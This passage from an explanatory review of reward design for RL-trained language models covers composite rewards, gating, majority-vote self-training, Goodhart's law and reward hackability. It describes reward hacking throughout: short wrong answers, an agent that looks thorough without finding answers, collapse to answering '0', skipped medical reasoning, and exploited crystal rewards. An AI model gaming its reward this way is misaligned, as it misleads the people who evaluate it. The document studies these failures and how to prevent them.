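Another version of the algorithm, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by the standard deviation. In the mathematical model, training with it leads to full solutions whenever the auxiliary weight is less than ρ times the main weight. This would make low auxiliary weights more dependable, but the main experiments used Dr. GRPO only with equal weights, and the models collapsed.

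Taking the minimum of the two rewards gives no reward for a short wrong answer, but this method also failed when one of the rewards was for brevity. It gives no reward for a correct answer that is too long, so a model that hasn't learned to write short solutions can get more reward by guessing. TAG avoids this by still giving half the reward for a correct long answer.

Li and colleagues also adapted a constrained method from Moskovitz and colleagues. It asks that at least half of all answers earn the auxiliary reward, and adjusts that reward's weight ν after each batch:

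new ν = max[0, ν + 0.05 × (0.5 − auxiliary rate)]

The weight starts at 0.5. If every answer is short, the weight drops by 0.025 per step and reaches 0 after 20 steps. The model then trains on correctness alone, but the final results are as bad as with the equal sum. The model had presumably stopped writing full solutions by the time the weight reached 0, so the correctness reward had nothing to reinforce.

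The constraint here required a minimum level of brevity but not of correctness, so the result is not evidence against constraints in general. A developer could instead set a minimum for accuracy and increase the correctness weight whenever the model fell below it.

Penalizing the models for moving away from the original model didn't solve the problem either. They still collapsed under the brevity reward when the penalty was weak, and they stopped learning when it was a hundred times stronger.

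### Is rebalancing the rewards enough?

Li and colleagues argue that rebalancing the rewards still fails if the method treats every reward alike, whereas Yuan and colleagues find that rebalancing can prevent most of the damage. The conflict is clearest for methods that normalise each reward separately within the group before adding them. MO-GRPO does this, and GDPO does the same but then normalises the total.

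The table applies several methods to the four answers to the opening maths problem. It compares answer 1, which is correct but misses both other requirements, with answer 2, which is wrong but meets both.

| Method | Advantage of the correct answer | Advantage of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | 0 | 1.41 |
| Weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.15 | 2.15 |
| GDPO | 0.10 | 1.41 |
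| AMRP, with the weights calculated for step 40 | 1.73 | −0.52 |
| TAG | 1.73 | −0.58 |

Normalising each reward separately lets the algorithm distinguish the correct answer from answer 3, which has the same sum, but it still favours the wrong answer. It also gives extra influence to whichever reward few answers in a group earn, so it strengthens the correctness reward when few answers are correct, but strengthens the brevity reward just as much when few are short.

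In Li and colleagues' experiments, MO-GRPO failed about as badly as the plain sum. Their theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, and in the mathematical model MO-GRPO sometimes does better than the sum. With ρ = 0.9, groups of eight and the same starting policy as in the earlier calculation (45 percent full solutions, 5 percent guesses), the policy ends up guessing when η = 0.1 but settles on full solutions when η = 0.2. If it starts with 50 percent full solutions and 20 percent guesses, however, it ends up guessing even when η = 0.2.

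With equal weights, Yuan and colleagues got an average accuracy of 52.54 using GDPO, compared with 37.53 using GRPO. Adding AMRP to GDPO raised the average to 57.24. PPO with equal weights reached 54.34 without any special treatment of the separate rewards, so part of the accuracy loss in the original experiment seems to come from GRPO. But the equal-weight results for GDPO and PPO are both below the untrained model's 55.92, and each comes from a single run.

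Two differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues rewarded any answer up to 2,800 tokens, which leaves room for a full solution to many problems, while Li and colleagues required fewer than 200. Yuan and colleagues' model also solved more than half of the test problems before training. When a model already earns all the rewards together on many problems, a shortcut can add less to its total reward.

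Neither team tested the other's method. Li and colleagues' theorem assumes a fixed aggregation rule, so it doesn't show that AMRP must fail. The negative-answer reward would still be a hard test, because AMRP gives more weight to whichever reward is lowest. Negative answers were much rarer than correct ones in Li and colleagues' untrained models, so AMRP would probably give more weight to the negative-answer reward at first. It would shift weight back to correctness as negative answers became common, but the model might end up giving a mixture of negative and correct answers.

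AMRP lets a developer specify that one reward matters more. It reached 60.19 with a permanent preference for accuracy in the ratio 1.5 to 0.75 to 0.75, and 57.39 when that ratio was only the starting point. Because accuracy is preferred but not required, a wrong answer can still receive some reward.

When one reward clearly matters most and a program can check it, the present evidence favours the gate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that TAG doesn't handle more than one main reward, or tasks where no reward deserves priority. A developer who wants answers to be both correct and well supported by citations may not want the reward for either to depend entirely on the other, and adaptive weights suit that case better. The gate also can't help when the model never succeeds, since every answer then scores 0.

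### A search agent that learned to look thorough

Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar failure in an agent that answers questions by searching. The reward was the sum of five components. The agent earned points for the overlap between its answer and the correct one (the F1 score, from 0 to 1) and for using words from the retrieved passages. It lost points for the number of searches, repeated queries and invalid commands.

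Around step 500, the agent answered about 26.8 percent of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, its training reward had risen to about 0.50 and about 88 percent of its answers counted as grounded in the retrieved text, but only 19.9 percent were exactly right. Training collapsed at step 1,302 as answers ran into the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and training collapsed again at step 1,416. He concluded that summing the rewards was the problem, because the agent could earn points for good habits without finding the answer.

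His solution was also a gate. Where σ is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, the new reward is

F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (all other components)

The other components are multiplied by 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an answer with an F1 of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Because F1 gives partial credit, the multiplier rises gradually, which helps an agent that seldom gets an answer exactly right. Verma warns that if F1 is almost always 0, so is the multiplier, and the agent can't learn the habits that the other components reward. He suggests first training such an agent on examples or easier questions.

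Three of the formula's components are penalties, which gives it a weakness that TAG lacks. The penalties don't apply to a completely wrong answer, however many searches the agent made. If the other components add up to less than about −1.4, a perfect answer scores below a completely wrong one. A developer can prevent this by keeping the penalties small enough.

Verma also tried rewarding the agent for correctness alone, measured by F1, but it made more and more pointless searches, and he stopped the run around step 600. In a later run without the gate, the agent avoided collapse but performed worse than it did with the gate. He then tried four versions that normalised each reward separately. None beat the gated reward, though one run ended early because it ran out of memory. He thinks separate normalisation didn't help because the components were too closely related.

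These are one practitioner's own runs, and some of the measurements are uncertain. Early comparisons used about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points on each. Two later tests of the best gated agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 30.8 and 23.1 percent, and Verma has not resolved the difference.

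## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

A gate like TAG works only if a program can check the answers. Developers who have questions but no answer key can reward a model for agreeing with itself. The model answers each question several times, and a program treats the most common final answer as correct. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0.

The method needs no labels, so it can even train a model on the questions that will be used to test it. Researchers call this test-time reinforcement learning.

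### When the vote is right and when it is wrong

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time. A vote among 32 answers will then pick the right one about 87 percent of the time, if a coin toss settles ties, so the vote is more reliable than any single answer. If the two shares are reversed, the vote is right only 13 percent of the time. If the wrong answers are scattered, a share of 30 percent is usually enough for the right answer to win.

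The table shows ten answers to each of two questions. The correct answer to both is 12, and the advantages are calculated as in GRPO, which compares each answer with the others in its group.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for 12 (correct) | 6 | 3 |
| Votes for 15 | 3 | 6 |
| Votes for 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer that earns the reward | 12 | 15 |
| Advantage of a correct answer, majority vote | 0.82 | −1.22 |
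| Advantage of a correct answer, answer key | 0.82 | 1.53 |

On question 1, the vote trains the model exactly as an answer key would. On question 2, it makes the correct answer less likely, so 15 will probably win the next vote by a larger margin.

### Accuracy rises, then collapses

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this reward on three collections of maths problems. At each step the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems. When trained on two of the collections, the model's best accuracy on new competition problems was about double the untrained model's and roughly matched that of a model trained on the true answers.

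The third collection, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with rewards based on true answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. As it fell, the self-assigned reward jumped and the model moved sharply away from its original behaviour. The model eventually wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question. At 16 problems per step, the decline began before the model had seen every problem once. On MATH, one of the easier collections, accuracy also collapsed when training continued past two passes through the data.

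A model can earn full reward by giving the same answer to every question, because all its answers to each question then agree. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "0" to every maths problem. Similarly, an agent that always fails gets a perfect score for outcome consistency.

The method's success also depends heavily on what the model already knows. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems each. Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had been trained on a trillion extra tokens of mathematical text, gained from majority voting, in both maths and science. Good results with Qwen's maths models may therefore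 not carry over to other models.

### How a wrong answer locks in

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) argues that rewards derived from a model's own outputs mainly strengthen its existing preferences. Developers usually maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, normally the model before training. For a single question, the best policy is then

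π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)/Z

where π₀(y) is the reference model's probability of giving answer y, r(y) is the reward for that answer, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the most common answer earns 1 and all others earn 0, its odds are multiplied by e^(1/β), or about 22,000 when β is 0.1. An answer that starts with a share of 40 percent ends above 99.9 percent, whether it is right or wrong. A correct answer that starts at 35 percent almost disappears.

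This argument treats each question separately, so it doesn't explain the collapse to a constant answer. At first, "0" is an unlikely answer to most questions, and the formula would favour each question's own leading answer. A real model uses the same parameters for all questions, so training on one can change its answers to others. Shafayat and colleagues also used a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model, with a coefficient of 0.001.

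Agreement can also rise faster than accuracy without such a collapse. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. When they rewarded answers that matched the majority, the share of matching answers rose much faster than in training on the true answers and soon reached its maximum. Accuracy levelled off around step 125. Training on the majority answers raised accuracy from 7.5 to 22.1 percent, while training on the true answers raised it to 62.7 percent. The last figure is an upper bound, because that model was trained on the answers to its own test.

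*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) follows individual problems through training in three models and reports that 21.6 percent got worse, while only 0.7 percent went from unsolved to solved. This comparison makes the training method look worse than it is because it leaves out improvement on problems a model could already solve. For example, Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8 percent of problems in the MATH-500 benchmark, but its average accuracy rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent.

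Among the MATH-500 problems that this model ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the correct answer won about 58 percent of the votes held at first and almost none by the last third of training. Some decline was inevitable because Lin and colleagues selected these problems by their outcome. But the result shows that a correct answer can lead at first and still lose, which the formula for a single question doesn't allow.

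### Predicting which answer will win

The initial leader can lose because each vote uses only a small sample of answers. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculated how often this happens when two answers are close. Let ζ be the logarithm of the ratio between their starting probabilities. If each answer could be adjusted independently, the chance that the runner-up wins would be approximately

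1 − Φ(ζ/(σ√η))

where Φ is the normal distribution function, η is the effective size of a training step, and σ measures the noise from the votes. In one simulated example, the runner-up won 30 percent of the time. Steps a quarter as large would halve √η and reduce its chance to about 15 percent.

A neural network can't adjust each answer independently. When training makes a third answer less likely, it may also lower one of the two leading answers more than the other. Hwang and colleagues therefore replace ζ with ζ + B, where B is the expected change in the gap between the leaders from these side effects. They calculate B from the model before training. B doesn't shrink with the step size, so training with smaller steps makes the outcome more predictable, which can make the initial leader more certain to lose.

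In tests on ten-option multiple-choice questions with three models of up to 7 billion parameters, a simulation based on measurements taken before training predicted the winners better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.057 to 0.084 below the statistical model's in the settings with separately trained questions that had not served as the reference. However, the probabilities were not always well calibrated.

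When 64 questions shared the same parameters, the answer that led at the start won on only 68 percent of them, compared with 83 percent when each question was trained separately. Hwang and colleagues continued training on sets containing 1,792 questions where one answer had already reached a probability of 95 percent, and that answer kept its lead on all of them. These models answered with a single letter, so the predictions may not work for long written solutions.

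### When wrong votes cancel out

A wrong vote on one question doesn't necessarily make the model worse overall. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that each training step adds up the updates from many questions and applies the sum to shared parameters. At practical batch sizes, a question's own update accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question. If wrong votes on different questions push the model in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel out.

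Wilson and colleagues measured this with the cosine between two updates, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Two updates based on true answers to different questions had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, so the researchers corrected for this sampling noise. The corrected cosine between majority-vote and true-answer updates was between 0.997 and 1.013 for all five models they tested. These values are estimates, so they can exceed 1 even though the true cosine can't.

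They also derived how far wrong votes turn the update away from the right direction. Let R be the size of the sideways part of the majority-vote update, relative to the true-answer update. Then

R² = ε × (s²/g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ]/[1 + (B − 1)ρ]

Here B is the number of questions in the batch, ε is the share with a wrong vote, s is the typical size of one question's sideways error, and g is the typical size of its true-answer update. The terms ρₑ and ρ measure how closely the errors and the true-answer updates, respectively, align in direction across questions. The table gives R when 30 percent of votes are wrong, s equals g, and ρ is 0.02, which is close to what Wilson and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B-Base.

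| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors (ρₑ = 0) | Errors that share a direction (ρₑ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Larger batches remove unrelated errors, but no batch size brings R below about 0.3 when the errors share a direction. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors were about as unrelated as those from a random reward.

An experiment with deliberately wrong labels supports this explanation. Wilson and colleagues reversed some of the true rewards for one set of answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one version, they chose which rewards to reverse at random. In the other, they reversed those for the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, which favours short answers on every question.

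| Reward | Answers with the wrong reward | Corrected cosine with the true-answer update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Reversed by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Reversed by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

With the same number of errors, random ones left the direction intact and systematic ones almost destroyed it.

Majority-vote training can correct wrong majorities on questions outside the training set. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps and tested it on 134 hard problems, 66 of which had a wrong majority at the start. Training corrected 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling the answers would have changed. Analyzing each question separately can't explain this, because the model never trained on these problems.

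Training with majority voting raised single-attempt accuracy on all of MATH-500 by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 for training with true answers. But it raised the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers from 74.7 percent to only 77.2, while training with true answers raised it to 84.5. Majority voting therefore mostly taught the model to give its preferred answer more reliably.

According to Wilson and colleagues, majority voting can replace true answers when the model's mistakes are specific to individual questions. It should fail when many questions trigger the same misconception, or when the model sees the same questions so often that its errors add up. The second problem could arise in test-time training on 30 competition problems. The batch must also be large enough, well above about 50 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base.

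These conditions may help explain why Shafayat and colleagues saw a collapse. They used batches of only 16 questions, and accuracy peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 questions. Wilson and colleagues used batches of 256 but stopped after 5,120 questions, so their model might have collapsed with more training. This comparison is rough because the models and settings differ. Wilson and colleagues also trained only one model. It belongs to a family that can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness, and its outputs became much more random after step 15.

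### Which safeguards work?

The simplest safeguard is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at almost the same step on every test set, so 1 percent of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, was enough to choose a stopping point. Stopping early doesn't raise the peak accuracy. "How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?" reports that accuracy rose and then fell with every self-derived reward it tested, and only the timing differed. Small, specialised datasets were an exception. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on 30 problems the model soon agrees with itself on all of them, so its reward can't increase any further.

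They also tried using the original model's majority answers as fixed labels. The model can't raise its reward by changing these labels, and training was much more stable, with similar accuracy. But Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels, though nearly as accurate as new ones, produced far less of the update that true answers would produce, so fixing the labels seems to make training more stable but reduce how much the model learns.

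Training on easier questions worked well in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments. They selected the third of DAPO's questions on which the original model agreed with itself most, a method that requires no answer key. The model trained on these questions for three passes without collapsing and did about as well as one trained on true answers to all of DAPO. This is consistent with a majority vote being more likely to be right on easy questions. But this filter would also keep questions on which the model is confidently wrong.

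Other safeguards monitor the votes during training. Lin and colleagues track the flip rate, or how often a question's most common answer has changed in recent steps. It rises while several answers compete and falls once one becomes dominant. Their method, TTRL-Guard, reduces the reward while the flip rate is high and gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes. It also skips some updates on questions where a contested answer has since become dominant.

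| Model | Untrained | Majority vote | TTRL-Guard | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.3 | 24.1 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.3 | 42.3 | 45.5 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 57.6 | 59.7 | 59.5 |

The figures are average accuracies on four maths benchmarks. TTRL-Guard beats plain majority voting on all three models, but it clearly beats the best rival on only one. Lin and colleagues emphasise a relative gain of 54 percent on the 2025 AIME, where accuracy rose from 15.6 to 24.1 percent. That is a gain of fewer than three problems out of 30.

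Yang and colleagues instead reduce the updates on questions where the model gives very few different answers. This and a new way of weighting votes raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on three benchmarks from 51.6 to 53.8 percent. They made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

Zhang and colleagues look at the steps of a solution as well as its final answer. After each step, they calculate how likely the model is to give each of the final answers it has produced for that question. A solution is consistent if its own answer is the most likely one after most of its steps, and volatile if another answer is still more likely late in the solution. The reward rises with consistency and falls with volatility, and a bonus for less predictable steps encourages exploration.

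On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B reached 51.2 percent with this reward and 51.8 percent with GRPO and true answers. These scores don't show whether the reward would keep working in longer training. If every solution ends in "0", there is no competing answer, so every step counts as favouring "0" and consistency is perfect. Only the exploration bonus would then discourage a constant answer.

A developer can also prepare the model better before using majority votes. Rahman and colleagues first trained a Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 worked solutions. Majority-vote training then substantially improved this model but not the standard instruction-tuned version. Preparing the model on the final solutions without the reasoning didn't have this effect.

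External verification replaces the vote with evidence the model can't change by agreeing with itself. A computer can check an integral numerically, run a program against tests or verify a formal proof, even when finding the answer is hard. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* describes such checks in other researchers' work, but its own experiments used self-verification as the example. In self-verification, the reward comes from checking an answer, which is easier than finding one, rather than from the model's confidence or agreement with itself. Training this way kept improving the model without the collapse seen with those other rewards. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions have no comparable check. If people can check only a few answers, Hwang and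 colleagues suggest using their predictions to find the questions whose outcome is still open and labelling those.

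## Do more criteria make a score harder to game, and how can it be tested?

When people can check only a few answers, adding criteria can make a score harder to game, because an agent that games one component may still do badly on the others. This works if the components have different errors and the agent can't raise its scores on them without doing its job better. But components often share errors, and adding a component can introduce a new exploit.

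### Four ways a score can lose track of its goal

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the failures behind Goodhart's law into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They model a single measure for simplicity, but note that several measures used together behave similarly.

Regressional failure comes from ordinary measurement error, so the top scorer was probably lucky as well as good. More components help because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose true quality and each component's error are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and one agent's components average 2 points above the mean. The table shows how far above the mean its true quality should be.

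| Number of components | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.23 |
| 16 | 1.88 | 1.31 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 1.33 |

If the components' errors are correlated, a third of the agent's lead is luck no matter how many components the score has. Consistency scores are prone to correlated errors because total gain, drawdown and standard deviation all come from the same periods, so an agent that happened to avoid a crash looks better on all three.

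Combining the ratings of several reward models, for example by taking the average or the lowest, has the same limit. Coste and colleagues (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023) and Eisenstein and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) found that such ensembles reduce over-optimisation. The ensembles don't end it, because their models tend to make the same errors.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional failure the easiest kind to beat, since an evaluator who knows the size of the errors can use Bayes' theorem to correct for them. Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes an agent into a range where the score no longer matches the goal. It is harder to anticipate because the mismatch doesn't show up in ordinary cases. For instance, steadier results may well indicate greater skill among agents that trade, but an agent that never trades has the steadiest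 results of all. Requiring a minimum number of trades would catch that agent where a drawdown penalty wouldn't, although it might encourage pointless trades.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage from optimizing a measure depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. If very large gaps are common enough, pushing the measure higher can harm the goal, not just fail to help it. This is a reason to cap ratios such as the Sortino ratio, which can become extremely large on records with few losses.

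Causal failure occurs when someone raises a measure without affecting the thing that made it a good indicator. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the paper behind Gao and colleagues' "gold" reward experiment, gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers are long, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. Training can likewise raise the agreement between a model's answers without making them more accurate. Adding another component to the score helps only if the same change doesn't raise that component too. The format and length rewards failed this condition, since cutting answers short raised both.

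In adversarial failure, another party with its own goals manipulates the measure, as entrants in the Home Credit competition could. For example, a company that sells an agent could have it store its first answer to each task and repeat that answer on later attempts. If the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on every task, its pass^5 would rise from 33 to 80 percent, but its average success rate would stay the same. Adding outcome consistency to the score would increase the gain from this trick. Changing small details of the task between attempts would make the trick harder.

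Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their experiment because their models were not capable enough. They warned that their results might not hold for more capable ones, and models have improved greatly since 2022.

### What happens to the criteria a score leaves out

Few composite scores include everything their users care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens to the things a score leaves out. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. An AI system optimises a proxy that includes only some of these attributes.

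Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. When the proxy includes any two of the attributes, the total value eventually falls below its starting level.

We can calculate the effect of adding criteria in this example if we assume that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the site starts with values of 2, 4, 6 and 6, which add up to 18. The table shows the result of fully optimising an equally weighted proxy.

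| Attributes in the proxy | Value of each included attribute | Value of each omitted attribute | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 5 | None omitted | 20 |

Each criterion added to the proxy improves the outcome, but even a proxy with three of the four criteria leaves the site worse off than it was at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when optimisation settles on a final state, the attributes the proxy omits are at their lowest possible values. The loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and gains elsewhere can't keep making up for its decline. The proof assumes that the system eventually reaches the proxy's maximum and that every improvement uses resources that could have gone elsewhere. An omitted attribute may not fall if the system stops early or if improving a measured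 attribute also improves it.

Adding a component to a score therefore protects the attribute it measures, but not those the score still omits. For instance, a trading score that adds drawdown to return still gives an agent no reason to avoid trades that would be hard to reverse in a crisis. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the designer either let the reward refer to the full state of the world, for example by penalising large changes to it, or keep revising the proxy as its effects become visible.

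### Can a proxy ever be completely safe?

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the average total reward under one and lowers it under the other. Their main theorem is that a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same value. This holds for any set of policies that allows small adjustments in every direction, such as the set of all policies that may choose actions at random.

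The household robot's reward, which counts the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen, is safe only if the robot can't act at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90 percent of the time. Its average reward is 0.9, and its owner gets 1.9 clean rooms on average. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, its reward rises to 1, but its owner gets just one clean room.

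Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem, because they can still be adjusted slightly in every direction. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies helps because there is then always a safe proxy that differs from the true reward, although the designer still has to find it.

Weights matter even for a finite list. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a robot that either cleans a room or doesn't can safely have equal rewards for all three. If the kitchen is worth 3, equal rewards are hackable. Cleaning the attic and bedroom then earns a reward of 2, compared with 1 for cleaning only the kitchen, but is worth 2.5 to the owner instead of 3.

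A weighted sum of rewards is itself a reward, so the theorem applies to it however many components it has. Adding a component makes the sum completely safe only if the sum then ranks every policy correctly. The theorem covers environments with a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on what happens at each step. It doesn't cover a penalty on the variance of the total reward, but the agent that throws gains away showed that such a penalty can be hacked too.

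Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A pair of rewards counts as hackable even if training would never find any policy that reveals the conflict. They cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues tested deliberately flawed proxies and found hacking in five of nine settings. More criteria can therefore make hacking rarer or less harmful without making it impossible.

### Penalties for known exploits

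The simplest use of an extra component is to penalise an exploit that developers have already seen. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, did this with models that answer multiple-choice medical questions. The models had to write their reasoning in one marked section and their answer in another. Some stated the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning, and others reasoned outside the marked section. The new reward was

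1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × answer penalty − 0.3 × structure penalty

A program calculated the answer penalty by comparing the reasoning with a list of phrases such as "the correct answer is". The structure penalty applied when a reply contained too many words before the reasoning section.

Bin Tarek and Beheshti trained two models with 3 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from medical exams. They tested each model on 200 other exam questions and 200 health questions from a different benchmark. The table shows the percentage of replies that used either exploit.

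| Version | Llama, exam questions | Llama, other health questions | Qwen, exam questions | Qwen, other health questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3 | 30 | 60 | 57 |
| Trained without the penalties | 11 | 32 | 23 | 45 |
| Trained with the penalties | 6 | 36 | 5 | 20 |

The penalties clearly helped Qwen on both tests, and its accuracy didn't fall. Llama's drop from 11 to 6 percent is less certain with only 200 questions, and its rise from 32 to 36 percent on the other health questions could easily be chance. Its accuracy on those questions fell from 20 to 15 percent.

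A more basic weakness is that the program that counted exploits used the same phrase list and word limit as the penalties, so a model that learned to reword its shortcuts would also seem to have improved. In a separate comparison, the overall exploit rate fell from 13 to 2 percent, almost entirely because of the structure penalty. The answer exploit was rare even without a penalty, at 1 percent or less.

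Human judgments could have provided an independent check. Bin Tarek and Beheshti report that, in 150 comparisons, fifteen people chose the Llama model trained with penalties more than five times as often as the original Llama. But this preference may come from the training in general rather than from the penalties. The reported figures are also inconsistent. A preference that strong in 150 comparisons would give a chi-square statistic, which measures how far the choices are from an even split, of at least 27, but the paper reports 13.4.

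### Repairs that created new exploits

A crystal-generation project shows what can happen when training keeps searching for gaps in a score. Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, used GRPO to train a model that proposes new materials. They wanted crystals that were nearly stable, different from one another and not yet known. They estimated stability by calculating each crystal's energy with a fast machine-learned model and comparing it with the energy of the lowest-energy combination of known materials made from the same elements.

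They found that the policy exploited one version of the reward after another.

| Reward | What the policy learned to propose | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Rises without limit as a crystal appears more stable | Lithium–oxygen compounds that the energy model wrongly rated as extremely stable | Stop raising the reward once a crystal is as stable as the known materials |
| Capped | Crystals made of elements with few known materials to compete against | Ignore crystals with fewer than 12 relevant reference materials |
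| Capped, with poorly referenced crystals ignored | Single elements, such as magnesium, packed in a new pattern | Give single-element crystals a fixed penalty |

The rule for ignoring crystals was intended to prevent unreliable claims. But because of it, an ignored proposal could never count as below average, so GRPO never made it less likely. During training, the share of ignored proposals rose from 19 to 58 percent, and nearly all of the increase came from single elements.

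The public benchmark did not detect this exploit. It counts any proposal that is nearly stable, unique and new as a success, and a repacked metal meets all three criteria. Without the last repair, the success rate rose from 13.4 percent before training to 37.6 percent, but single elements made up 53.5 percent of the successes. With single elements excluded, the rate rose only from about 13 to 17 percent. With the repair, the full success rate reached 45.5 percent, and single elements made up 0.4 percent of the successes.

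Most of this gain seems to be real. Density functional theory, a slower physics calculation not used in any of the rewards, confirmed that 20 of the 22 crystals checked from the final model were nearly stable. But this result applies only to crystals with enough reference materials. About 24 percent of the final model's successes had too few, and the physics calculation can't settle those cases because it lacks the same competing materials.

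Training greatly increased the number of nearly stable crystals, which the reward favoured, but other results did not improve. The share of proposals that passed the benchmark's basic structural checks fell from 94.1 to 69.8 percent. Of 2,500 proposals, 7 counted as fully stable, unique and new, compared with 8 before training.

Prakash and colleagues in effect revised the proxy over time, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. The added criteria worked only because the researchers examined the policy's outputs instead of relying on the benchmark score.

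### Checks to run before using a score

A designer can find many flaws in a score before anyone competes or trains on it. One check is to lower results in sample records and see whether the score ever rises. If it does, a dominated policy, which is never better than another and sometimes worse, can win. The records need to include declines, crashes and long flat stretches, because some flaws appear only in those conditions. For example, the Home Credit formula can look safe on records in which accuracy improves, because its penalty for decline is then zero. A score that passes this check may still measure the wrong things.

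Another check is to score policies that require no skill, such as doing nothing, always failing or always giving the same answer. The table compares some of them with more useful policies.

| Score | Policy without skill | Its score | A more useful policy that scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain minus drawdown minus standard deviation | Does nothing | 0 | Agent B with its gain of 24 in the first period: −0.55 |
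| Outcome consistency | Always fails | 1 | Succeeds 90 percent of the time on every task: 0.64 |
| Majority-vote reward | Answers "0" to every question | 1 | Gives the correct answer 60 percent of the time: 0.6 on average |
| Sum of correctness, format and length | Gives short, well-formatted wrong answers | 2 | Gives correct answers that miss both other requirements: 1 |

Even the simple composite used for agents A and B fails this check, because it ranks an agent that does nothing above one that gained 16. The check can find only exploits that the designer thinks of, and few people would have thought of repacked magnesium. A short trial training run, followed by a close look at the highest-scoring outputs, can reveal others, but it may miss exploits that take longer to learn.

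To check whether the test would miss a rare large loss, the designer can run it on an agent known to risk one, such as an agent that takes the bet that usually gains 1 but occasionally loses 150. If that agent outranks one with a slightly smaller but reliable gain, the test needs many more periods, deliberately created crises or an inspection of what the agent holds. Even with these changes, the test covers only the disasters that someone has thought of.

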